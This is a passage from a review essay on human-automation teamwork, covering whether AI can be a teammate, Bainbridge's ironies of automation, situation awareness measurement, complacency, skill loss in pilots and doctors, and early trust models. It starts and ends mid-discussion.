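- **Shared mental models.** A mental model is a working picture of the task, the equipment and the other members. If these pictures agree closely enough, each member can predict what the others will need.
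- **Communication in both directions.** The drone sends information before the pilot asks for it, and the pilot can explain a change of plan.

Much of this was already in the ten challenges that Klein and colleagues set out in 2004. Proponents of the teammate view go further by giving the machine a role and expecting it to take the initiative. Lyons and colleagues base their case largely on research showing that human teams usually do better when members offer information unprompted. They also suggest that people would work more smoothly with a machine that engaged the social habits humans evolved for hunting and warfare. This is plausible, but research on human teams cannot show that a machine would produce the same benefit.

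### From the Pilot's Associate to human-autonomy teaming

Miller (2006) traces the idea of an "associate" for a military pilot to work by Reising in 1978. In February 1986 it became a programme called the Pilot's Associate, run by DARPA with the Air Force. Military systems were giving operators more information than they could use, and the sponsors hoped that expert systems could help. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA's managers also doubted that they could win support in Washington for a broad programme of computing research, so they built their pitch around three military systems that politicians could picture, including the Pilot's Associate.

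*Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) describes a set of cooperating programs. One assessed the situation outside the aircraft, another assessed the state of the aircraft, two made plans, and a fifth communicated with the pilot. If an enemy radar locked on while an engine was overheating, the first two programs would detect the radar and the loss of power, and the planners would look for an escape route that the weakened engine could manage. The interface would then show the route to the pilot, who would still decide whether to fly it.

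The US Army followed with a version for attack helicopters. Miller's *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* describes an interface that estimated the crew's intentions, chose which pages and symbols to display, and allocated tasks. It was an early attempt to give a machine a model of the people it worked with.

The name "human-autonomy teaming" came later, and researchers used it loosely. O'Neill, in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, complained that the field had no common criteria and mixed up its terms. O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues tried to fix this in a 2022 review. Stensrud (2023) quotes their definition of such a team as "at least one human working cooperatively with at least one autonomous agent". An autonomous agent, in turn, is a computer entity that to some degree governs its own decisions, adaptation and communication. McNeese, in *Key Criteria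 and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, lists the tests that a study had to pass:

1. Two or more members work interdependently towards a common goal.
2. At least one member is an autonomous agent.
3. The agent has a unique role and a significant degree of agency.

Seventy-six studies passed. The tests are stricter than they look. A program that marks suspicious spots on a scan probably fails the third test, because it does nothing until someone gives it a scan, and the radiologist is looking for the same spots. The F-16's automatic recovery system has a unique role and acts on its own, but it arguably fails the first because it and the pilot hardly work together once it begins. Other definitions are even stricter. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* reserves "teaming" for the most interdependent kind of collaboration that also involves social bonding, which would exclude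 a drone that nobody felt attached to.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee on military uses of AI, defended the teammate idea on functional grounds. A team needs members whose work depends on one another's, but they need not all be human. A soldier relies on a rifle, a helmet and a map, but these are tools because they have no interdependent capabilities. Several people who each report to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team either. Military units have long worked with dogs and other animals. After a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, soldiers, police, dogs and drones took part in the search, and the dogs did not need to search as a person would.

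The committee rejected the idea that teammates must have equal authority. It wanted a human in charge, partly because humans are legally and morally responsible and partly because they work better when they are engaged. It conceded that current AI fell "substantially short" of being an effective teammate, and treated building one as a goal for designers. The committee believed that pursuing this goal would produce better systems, but this was a judgement rather than an experimental result.

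### A software pilot in a crew of three

Nancy Cooke, Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir and their colleagues tested a machine as a member of crews that flew a simulated drone to photograph targets on the ground. The navigator planned the route, the pilot controlled speed and altitude, and the photographer set the camera and took the pictures. None of them could succeed alone. If a photograph needed a certain altitude, for example, the photographer had to tell the pilot in time, and the pilot had to know the picture was good enough before flying on.

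*How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* describes three kinds of crew, all communicating by typed messages in sessions of about six and a half hours:

| Crew | Pilot | Navigator and photographer |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A novice | Novices |
| Expert | A person expert at flying the simulated drone | Novices |
| Synthetic | A program built to imitate human thinking | Novices |

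Lyons and colleagues recount that the crews with the software pilot scored about as well overall as the control crews, and that both scored below the crews with an expert. But the crews with the software pilot took longer on each target and volunteered less information.

Matching a novice at a difficult job was an achievement for the programmers. But the expert is the more relevant comparison for high-stakes work, since nobody would put a novice in charge of a real mission. The expert was presumably better at both flying and keeping the others informed, so the gap in scores does not measure how much each skill contributed.

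The weakness in communication mattered more when something went wrong. *Conversation dynamics in a multiplayer video game with knowledge asymmetry* reports that crews with an artificial agent communicated in more rigid patterns than all-human crews and performed worse when they met unexpected barriers. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a 2026 review, reports that such crews scored significantly lower on a measure of how well members become aware of a situation together. It attributes the difference to the agents' failure to anticipate and coordinate, especially during unexpected events.

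Both sides can cite these results. They support the claim that a crew member needs skill at teamwork as well as at the task, because the software pilot could fly but held the crew back by seldom volunteering information. They also show that a machine can fill a teammate's role without having a teammate's abilities. The software pilot predates today's language models, which would surely write better messages but might not anticipate when the photographer is about to need a lower altitude. A crew would have to test that during surprises as well as in routine flying.

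### Groom and Nass on what machines lack

In 2007 Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass challenged the assumption that robots would succeed as teammates. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, and that human teams will therefore reject them. Groom, in *What's the Best Role for a Robot?*, developed the argument a year later:

1. Successful teammates share a goal and a mental model, put the group's needs before their own, know their roles, and trust each other.
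2. People establish whether all this is true by talking, so a teammate must be able to hold a conversation.
3. Robots have a few simple goals that a person has set. A human rescuer tries at the same time to survive, to protect the others and to finish the job.
4. A robot may therefore do something no colleague would do, such as driving into a burning space and destroying itself.
5. People who had accepted it as a teammate will feel frustrated and even betrayed.

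Groom and Nass thought that calling a robot a teammate encourages people to treat it like a human teammate. Nass's earlier work gives this some support. He had found that people respond socially to computers even when they know the computers aren't human, and that even computer experts are polite to computers. Groom and Nass wrote, "When expectations go unmet, a negative response is unavoidable."

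Groom added that no robot had come close to taking full part in a conversation, which was true in 2008 but no longer is. This weakens step 2 and may strengthen step 5, because people expect a machine that talks like a colleague to have a colleague's judgement. The National Academies' example of search dogs is a better reply. A dog has no human mental model and cannot discuss the mission, yet handlers work with dogs successfully because they know what to expect from them. So a machine can be useful in a team without resembling a person, as long as its colleagues have learned how it differs from one.

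### Shneiderman's case for powerful tools

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, rejects the teammate idea. In *Human Centered AI* (2021), he calls the familiar picture of a human hand shaking a robot's "archaic and misguided". He wants people to steer AI instead of accepting decisions on matters such as mortgages, jobs and parole from algorithms they can neither see nor influence.

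Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats human control and computer automation as separate quantities, so a design can have a great deal of both. On the ten-level scale of 1978, by contrast, more of one generally meant less of the other. His model is the Mars rover, which avoids obstacles by itself while dozens of people on Earth control its systems. He calls such machines "tele-bots", and uses "supertools" for devices such as telescopes and bulldozers that greatly extend what a person can do.

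Shneiderman, in *Hitting the Books*, objects to treating machines as teammates mainly because of responsibility. No legal system holds a computer liable. Neil Armstrong landed on the Moon with a great deal of automation, but he was in charge and the lunar module was not a partner. The makers of the Da Vinci surgical robot state that the surgeon performs the operation, by guiding instruments from a console. The US Air Force changed its term for drones from "unmanned" to "remotely piloted" vehicles to make responsibility clear. Clear responsibility matters most after a death, when an investigator has to establish who could have prevented it. People who think of the drone as a crew member may be tempted to put part of the blame on it, even though it cannot be held accountable.

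He also argues that the teammate idea leads to worse designs, because designers imitate people and neglect what computers do better. One team building a rescue robot had it describe what was in front of its camera in text messages, although a photograph or video would have given the operators far more detail, faster. This illustrates the mistake well, but it is only one case. His further claim that people are the creative force is less convincing now, given AI's recent mathematical proofs.

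### Where the two sides differ

The two sides disagree less about responsibility than their language suggests. Shneiderman and the National Academies both want a human in charge. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* that AI agents have become active team members, but they accept that an AI cannot be entirely responsible for a decision. An article in *Communications of the ACM* defends "co-pilot" as a name for AI because a co-pilot takes direction from the pilot, who makes the critical decisions. The two sides still dispute whether the word "teammate" makes operators feel less responsible or designers less careful. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same machine with different descriptions.

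Expectations are also measurable. The National Academies committee proposed an over-promise rate:

over-promise rate = situations in which the AI falls short of what people expected ÷ all situations in which it is involved

Suppose an AI takes part in 200 situations and disappoints its users in 30, a rate of 15 percent. If training teaches the users not to expect help in 20 of those 30, the rate falls to 5 percent with no change in the machine. Shneiderman would lower expectations by dropping the word "teammate", but this might achieve less than he hopes, because people also form attachments to machines designed as tools. Groom cites a study in which half of the families with a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, formed a social relationship with it. They named it and spoke to it, and some arranged for several Roombas to clean together. Soldiers have reportedly grieved over damaged bomb-disposal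 robots. People therefore seem to need experience of a machine's limits more than a different name for it.

The deepest disagreement is about whether people or the machine should take the initiative. In the drone experiments, a better software pilot might have noticed that it lacked the altitude for the next photograph and asked for it. A designer following Shneiderman might instead have shown the whole crew a display with the missing altitude in red. The first design relies on the machine to recognise what is missing and choose when to interrupt, while the second leaves the initiative with people, who may be too busy to look at the display. A display seems safer when people have time to look at it, and an interruption when they do not, as when ice is building up on the wings.

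Other differences are only differences in wording. *Teammates Instead of Tools* reports an experiment in which each participant supervised four software agents searching for targets. The experimenters varied whether the agents gave no help, offered advice, acted once the participant consented, or acted unless the participant changed the decision. Sheridan and Verplank had described such arrangements in 1978 without calling the computer a teammate. Bruni and colleagues, who build these systems, found the debate between "tool" and "teammate" "quite sterile" and proposed "sidekick" instead. Shneiderman had already listed that word among the appealing images that may mislead users.

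### Whether "team" names one thing

If researchers used "team" for one kind of arrangement, a reader could at least combine their findings. Two audits published in 2026 tested this. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, searched for papers on "human-AI teams" and were left with 252 after excluding those that were irrelevant or inaccessible. They then dropped 111 because the authors used the phrase only for the performance of a system with people and AI in it, and gave no further account of the arrangement. From the rest they analysed 53 papers containing 54 experiments. They classified each by how the members depended on one another, whether they could swap roles, who led, and how they communicated. Five types covered 42 of the experiments:

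| Type | Experiments | Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | An AI and a person take turns, and one of them stays in charge | A person labels photographs of dogs after seeing the AI's answer |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles all work together | A crew photographs targets from the air |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person and one AI need each other's help repeatedly, with one in charge | Each can do only part of the work in a cooking game |
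| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI could swap roles, and share the lead | They try to score goals in a video game |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members could swap roles, and share the lead | A group answers a multiple-choice quiz |

The largest group consists mostly of decision aids, which advise a person who then makes the decision. Many of these would fail O'Neill and colleagues' test of agency. Across all the papers, 34 involved one person with one AI, and in 20 the goal was to win a game. Hughes alone classified the papers, and another reader might classify some differently. But labelling dogs clearly differs from flying in a crew, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

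Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, examined how far reviewers can rely on titles and abstracts. They read 86 papers in full. On first screening, 74 had looked like core evidence about people working with AI, and 12 had looked marginal. After the full reading, they removed 36 of the 74 from the core because these were theory or background, informed only the general mechanism, or did not make clear who had worked with whom. They added four of the 12 marginal papers to the core.

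Team vocabulary did not reliably indicate that a paper studied a human team. Of 27 papers about one person with one AI, 14 described their results in terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination", as did 20 of the 23 about several people working with an AI. A reviewer who selected these papers by their team vocabulary would collect 34, of which 41 percent involved no human team. Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output.

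Shi and colleagues chose their papers to cover varied arrangements, so the share that dropped out, half, may not hold for all such research. Two of their coders agreed on the arrangement in only 9 of the 16 papers that both had read, before the lead researcher settled the differences. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the disagreement suggests that many papers describe poorly who did what.

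This has practical consequences in medicine. In one of the audited studies, endoscopists judged videos of lesions with and without an AI's advice. A hospital could use that study to judge whether advice helps a single doctor. In another, doctors and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive care teams with an AI agent. A hospital would need evidence like this to find out whether a nurse will speak up when the AI and the senior doctor are both wrong.

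## Can a person who monitors a machine stay aware and take over?

Designers usually expect a person to take over when a machine fails. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that this expectation is often unrealistic. She wrote mainly about process plants, where a computer keeps conditions such as temperature and pressure steady while an operator watches.

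### Bainbridge's argument

Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify. The operator gets whatever remains, usually monitoring the machine and taking over in an emergency.
2. Nobody can keep watching a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An alarm must therefore do the watching, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks.
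3. Skill at the controls fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of monitoring, the expert may perform like a beginner. He may also be unable to tell whether a swinging needle is a sign of the fault or the result of his own clumsy corrections.
4. Knowledge fades too. To handle an unfamiliar fault, the operator has to work out what the plant will do next, and people learn this by controlling a plant and seeing what happens.
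5. The operator needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. A monitor who has to act at once must act without it.
6. Emergencies call for more skill than ordinary control, but the operator who has been monitoring has less.

The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get practice on the job. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

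Some steps in Bainbridge's argument had better support than others. She called monitoring for rare faults "humanly impossible", citing Mackworth, but detection by Mackworth's observers fell by only about 10 percent after the first half-hour. The studies she cited on manual skill compared experienced operators with beginners rather than testing the same operators before and after automation, so her claim that an expert turns back into a beginner was an inference.

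Bainbridge found a different problem with asking operators to check a computer's decisions: "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator cannot check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But the company may have bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job.

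Her remedies depended on how much time a failure allows. If the operator has several minutes, he can work out what is happening and shut the plant down. With less time, he needs responses he has rehearsed on a realistic simulator until they are automatic. If a failure develops within seconds, a machine must respond, and if no reliable machine exists and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. To preserve skill, she suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. The alternative was simulator practice, but simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

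Bainbridge also cited evidence that automation can help an operator in trouble. Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots reported planning further ahead in emergencies when the autopilot was flying, presumably because it left them free to think. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a person monitoring a machine is better or worse prepared than someone at the controls.

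Nearly thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, reviewed cases from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. They relied on published cases, so they could not tell how widespread the problems were.

### Measuring what the operator knows

The up-to-date picture that Bainbridge described is close to what researchers now call situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley gave the standard definition in 1988, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. An air traffic controller might see the heights and headings of two aircraft, understand that their paths cross, and foresee that they will be too close in two minutes. A controller who reaches only the first level knows where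 both aircraft are but does not realise that anything is wrong.

Endsley also developed the best-known way to measure situation awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Researchers first establish what an operator needs to know to do the job. They then run a simulation, freeze it at a moment the operator cannot predict, and blank the displays. The operator answers questions from memory, and the simulation resumes. The researchers compare the answers with the computer's record of the situation at the freeze.

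For an air traffic controller, the questions might look like this:

| Level | Question | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Where is each aircraft? | A mark on a blank map within a set distance of the true position |
| Perception | How high is each aircraft? | A figure within a set margin, such as 300 feet |
| Understanding | Which aircraft are not following their instructions? | The same aircraft as in the computer's record |
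| Projection | Which aircraft must you hand to the next controller within two minutes? | The aircraft that would reach the boundary in that time |
| Projection | Which pairs will come too close if they keep to their present courses? | The pairs that the computer calculates |

Each answer is right or wrong, and the score for a question is the percentage of correct answers over many freezes. Suppose a controller gives the right heights at 18 of 20 freezes but identifies the coming conflicts at only 11. The scores are 90 percent for perception and 55 percent for projection. An average of 72.5 percent would hide that this controller sees the traffic but often fails to anticipate conflicts.

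Freezing the simulation to question the operator, as SAGAT does, tests his awareness before he knows the outcome. If researchers wait until the end, a participant who has just dealt with a failure can report what he learned from it, and one who missed it cannot rate how much he missed. But SAGAT tests memory, and an operator may not need to remember a height that he can look up in half a second. The Situation Present Assessment Method leaves the displays on and times the answers, on the theory that an aware operator knows where to look, but an operator may also answer slowly just because he is busy.

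### Complacency

Operators who can check a machine may still not do so. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this with 40 people in two experiments. The participants flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions that the system missed.

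The share of malfunctions that the automation caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant automation were much worse at noticing its failures. Overall, they caught about a third of the failures, while people with the changing automation caught about four-fifths. Parasuraman and colleagues called this the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance.

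When monitoring was the participants' only task, they caught nearly all the failures, and the pattern of reliability made no difference, so boredom alone cannot explain the result. Participants with other tasks seem to have shifted their attention from a machine whose behaviour never changed to the tasks that needed it.

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators divide their attention, objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher must know how much monitoring the machine's reliability warranted. Suppose a warning light stays on for 10 seconds, and a pilot with two other tasks can glance at it only every 20 seconds. The pilot will miss about half the warnings even if he divides his time in the best possible way.

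The 1993 experiments partly answer this objection because both groups had the same other tasks, yet one caught far more failures. But checking a machine more often makes sense if its reliability keeps changing, so the group with constant automation may have been less careless than the word "complacency" suggests. Designers have to deal with the missed failures either way. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, complacency occurs in experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

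### What more automation gains and costs

A person taking over from a machine has to do more than notice that it has failed. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a car navigation task and an expert system whose role ranged from offering advice to making the decisions itself. The system then failed, and the participants had to decide alone. After the failure, people who had been using full automation took longer to make decisions than people who had been working by hand, and they had lower situation awareness. They had perceived the facts about as well as the others but understood them less well.

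Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working on the problem to passively watching. Lecture slides from NASA connect this with the generation effect, people's tendency to remember what they produced themselves better than what they were shown. A navigator who has compared three routes knows why two of them were bad, but may not know this if the computer chose the route.

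Endsley and Kiris found less harm when people kept more control. This suggests a trade-off that Wickens and colleagues call the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. In their example, a computer helps surgeons navigate inside a patient. More automation should make the surgeons faster and more accurate while the computer works, but leave them worse off if it fails or makes an error.

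Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the idea in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments had been published with usable effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the versions of the system within each experiment from least to most automated. They then ranked the same versions by results, treating two as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match exactly and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

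| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that operators report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

If there were no ties, a correlation of 0.51 would mean that the more automated of two versions did better in routine work about three times out of four, and a correlation of −0.34 would mean that it did worse after a breakdown about two times out of three. The result for routine work is firmer. Individual experiments disagreed a good deal about the others. With more automation, situation awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and did not change in four.

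The researchers found a much stronger trade-off when a machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments with this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. They therefore advised designers to keep people involved in choosing actions if taking over is a serious concern. The advice is plausible and fits the explanation that people understand a situation better when they have to decide what to do about it. But only two of the six experiments with this change measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 correlation is much less reliable than it looks.

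A designer also cannot tell from rank correlations which version is safer, because they do not show the size of the gain or the loss. Suppose a more automated system reduces serious errors in routine work from 10 to 4 in every 10,000 hours, but raises the chance that the operator will mishandle a breakdown from 10 percent to 30 percent. With 20 breakdowns in those 10,000 hours, the less automated system has 10 + 2 = 12 errors and the more automated one has 4 + 6 = 10. With 40 breakdowns, the totals are 14 and 16. More automation is safer if breakdowns are rare enough, even though each one becomes more dangerous.

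### The nuclear control room studies

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the results of the 18 experiments would apply to professionals, since most of the experiments used students. They argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describes the four studies in nuclear plant simulators that led them to this view.

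In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. They were not used to automation that controlled the whole plant, so the study should have been a good chance to observe people "out of the loop", having lost awareness or skill because the machine was doing the work. An expert on the plant pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have lost track. The researchers combined these records with awareness scores, performance, video and interviews, and picked out 17 probable cases of people being out of the loop for closer study. They concluded that the expected decline in performance did not occur.

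A 1998 study raised the more basic problem that, in a real plant, it may be impossible to separate the amount of automation from the work itself. Three specialists had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classification by measuring how much the plant's automatic devices did, for how long, and how much the operators did by hand. Depending on which reasonable formula they used, they could get almost any classification.

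The other two studies, both from 2002, varied how much a computer helped people follow operating procedures. In the first, which mostly tested engineers working alone, automation made routine work more efficient but had no clear effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. The second tested licensed crews at four degrees of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) report in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* that the crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what was predicted. The expected effects on workload and the handling of failures did not appear.

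Wickens and colleagues replied that this experiment could not refute the lumberjack effect, mainly because the automation had not failed. A valve in the plant had stuck open, but the procedure system was still working and could help the crew respond. The experiment therefore did not show what happens when the procedure system itself gives a wrong instruction.

They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during a failure. The operators also reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty when more was automated, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight.

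The experiment also had just eight crews, so a comparison of two versions would detect a medium-sized difference (half a standard deviation) only about a quarter of the time. A crew that had already dealt with one stuck valve might also have been looking out for another.

Skraaning and Jamieson defended their choice of failure in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They used three aviation cases to argue that a narrow definition of automation failure leaves out much of what goes wrong in practice. For example, an automatic system may work exactly as designed but act on a false reading from a faulty sensor, and the crew then has as much trouble as if the system itself had broken.

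Designers need to know about failures such as a stuck valve, which is a realistic test of a procedure system. But as Wickens and colleagues point out, it does not test what happens when the procedure system misleads the crew. The nuclear studies give good reason not to assume that every kind of automation makes professionals less aware, but they do not show that professionals can recover when the automation they rely on goes wrong.

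The two sets of results may differ for several reasons besides the type of failure:

- Licensed operators have years of knowledge about their plant, whereas a student may know only what the last hour of the experiment has taught. The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise mattered, but only three of its experiments used experts.
- The crews were working through a procedure together, without the competing tasks that drew people's attention away in the 1993 experiments. Automation may have given them more time to study the plant.
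- Members of a crew can catch what one of them has missed.
- The procedure display may have made it easy to follow what the computer was doing. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, blames many problems in airliners on displays that do not tell pilots what the automation is trying to achieve or when it is approaching its limits.

Evidence from other complex work is also mixed. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) found that railway signallers reported less workload with more automation, in both normal running and disruption, and that performance varied least from person to person at the highest level of automation. Some studies show that drivers of partly automated cars look away from the road much more often, but *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that findings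 on both workload and where drivers look have been inconsistent.

### Whether situation awareness explains anything

Some critics think these experiments measure the wrong thing. In 1995 the psychologist John Flach warned that explanations based on situation awareness can be circular. For example, an investigator might say that a pilot flew into a hill because he had lost situation awareness, then cite the crash as evidence that he had lost it. Flach accepted the term as a name for something worth studying, but not as a cause.

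Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel went further in 2004, calling situation awareness and complacency "folk models". They argued that such terms relabel behaviour without breaking it down into anything more basic. In their view, saying that a crew missed a warning through complacency only repeats that the crew did not check. They also argued that explanations based on these terms are hard to prove wrong, because almost any error fits them, and that people apply the terms far beyond the situations in which anyone has studied them.

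Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers had defined these concepts, measured them separately from performance, and made predictions that could be proved wrong. Awareness is different from good performance, because an operator can be fully aware of a danger and choose the wrong response, or be unaware of it and come to no harm because the automation deals with it. They also argued that the distinctions are useful in design, since an overloaded operator needs a different remedy from one who does not understand what the machine is doing.

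The reply works for experiments that measure awareness with questions about the situation and measure the recovery separately. In such experiments, people with higher awareness scores took over faster after an automation problem. This finding is not true by definition, although more skilled people might do better on both measures.

Situation awareness works less well as an explanation when researchers infer it from mistakes. The 2014 meta-analysis counted some errors, such as following wrong advice from the automation, as signs of low situation awareness, so those results cannot show that low awareness caused the errors. Accident investigators have the same difficulty because they cannot pause the flight to question the crew. Endsley lists an airliner's 1992 crash near Strasbourg as only a "possible" loss of awareness of the autopilot's mode. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet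 per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees.

In 2006, Neville Stanton and his colleagues proposed instead that awareness belongs to the whole system, including its displays and documents, and not only to the people in it. In a control room, one operator may be following the reactor's pressure and another the turbine, while a screen shows which step of the procedure comes next. The supervisor may know none of these details but know whom to ask. The supervisor would score zero on a SAGAT question about the pressure, even though the crew has the information and can use it. Stanton's group therefore studied which information a task needs, who or what holds it at each stage, and how it gets to whoever needs it next.

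Lou and colleagues explain that Endsley, by contrast, defines a team's "shared" awareness as the degree to which its members have the same awareness of the things they all need to know. Stanton expected team members to see the same event differently because they have different jobs, and thought their views needed only to be compatible. Endsley objected that a display can hold information but cannot understand it.

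Which approach is more useful depends largely on the time available. If a crew has ten minutes to deal with a fault, getting the right information to the right person matters most. But a pilot who has five seconds, or whose screens have gone dark, has to rely mainly on what they already know, because there is no time to ask and perhaps nothing to read.

### Loss of skill

An operator who understands the situation may still have lost the skill to deal with it. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested Bainbridge's concern about fading skills by having 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of flying by hand, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without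 a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds tended to wander while the automation was flying had more of these problems.

In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann also found damage to manual skill. They asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator, using only the basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did.

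The two studies can be reconciled. Casner's pilots could have become slightly less accurate and still flown acceptably, while a comparison between large groups can detect small differences. Neither study isolates automation as the cause. Short-haul pilots use autopilots too, so the difference between the groups reflects how often they fly an approach by hand. Both studies support Bainbridge's view that operators keep the skills they use. They also suggest that airlines should have pilots practise diagnosis and navigation without the computer, as well as handling.

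Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues raised the same concern about doctors in a 2025 study. They examined records from four Polish centres that had begun using AI to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors judge the quality of colonoscopy partly by the share of patients in whom they find at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancer. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

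The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Before, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, when they were using AI for some other patients, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The difference was 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex.

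A fall of this size would matter, because a missed adenoma may grow into a cancer. But the study was observational, and the number of colonoscopies at the centres rose 74 percent, from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Busier doctors may have examined each patient less carefully, and the patients may have differed in ways the records did not capture.

The results with AI give another reason for caution. In the second period, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, also below the original 28.4 percent. Randomised trials have generally found that these systems raise detection. Either the doctors had lost so much skill in three months that the AI could not make up for it, or something else lowered detection in both groups. The second explanation seems at least as likely.

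Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark a polyp and searched less actively when it was off. A reminder might correct that habit, whereas lost skill would need retraining. A better study would randomly assign doctors, instead of patients, to work with or without AI for a year, and test them all without it at regular intervals. It could also track their eye movements to see whether they were searching less or failing to recognise what they saw.

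If the decline was real, it also casts doubt on Bainbridge's suggestion that a short period of hands-on work in every shift would preserve skill, because the Polish doctors were still doing 47 percent of their examinations without AI.

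## Does trust explain when people rely on machines?

An operator who has kept both awareness and skill still has to decide when to use them. Supervisory control made this decision routine, because the operator could leave a process to the computer or take it back. Operators did not always choose as designers had hoped. In the paper mills that Shoshana Zuboff studied in the 1980s, some operators rejected the new automatic controllers. One had always judged a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and felt uncomfortable away from the sights and smells of the equipment.

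Sheridan had suggested that trust might explain such choices, as it does between people. Bonnie Muir developed the idea in 1987. She held that people who trust a machine expect it to behave consistently, do its job competently and carry out its responsibilities, according to the summary in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998). The last expectation sounds odd because a machine has no sense of duty, though its designers may.

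Muir also thought that trust would grow in stages, as it often does between people, from predictability to dependability to faith. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, reports that her later experiments with Neville Moray found the reverse order. The operators began with faith because they had read what the controller was for before they saw it in operation.

### The pasteurisation plant

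John Lee and Moray studied these choices in a simulated plant for pasteurising juice. The operators had to heat the juice enough to make it safe without spoiling it. They could run each of three controls by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Sometimes a faulty pump delivered an average of 15 to 35 percent more or less than its setting. The operators rated their trust in the system from 1 to 10.

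Trust fell when a fault appeared and took several trials to recover. Lee and Moray (1992) fitted an equation to the ratings, which Raeth and Reising reproduce. With the coefficients multiplied out and rounded, it is:

trust now = 0.57 × last trust − 0.74 × fault now + 0.30 × last fault + 0.062 × performance now − 0.013 × last performance

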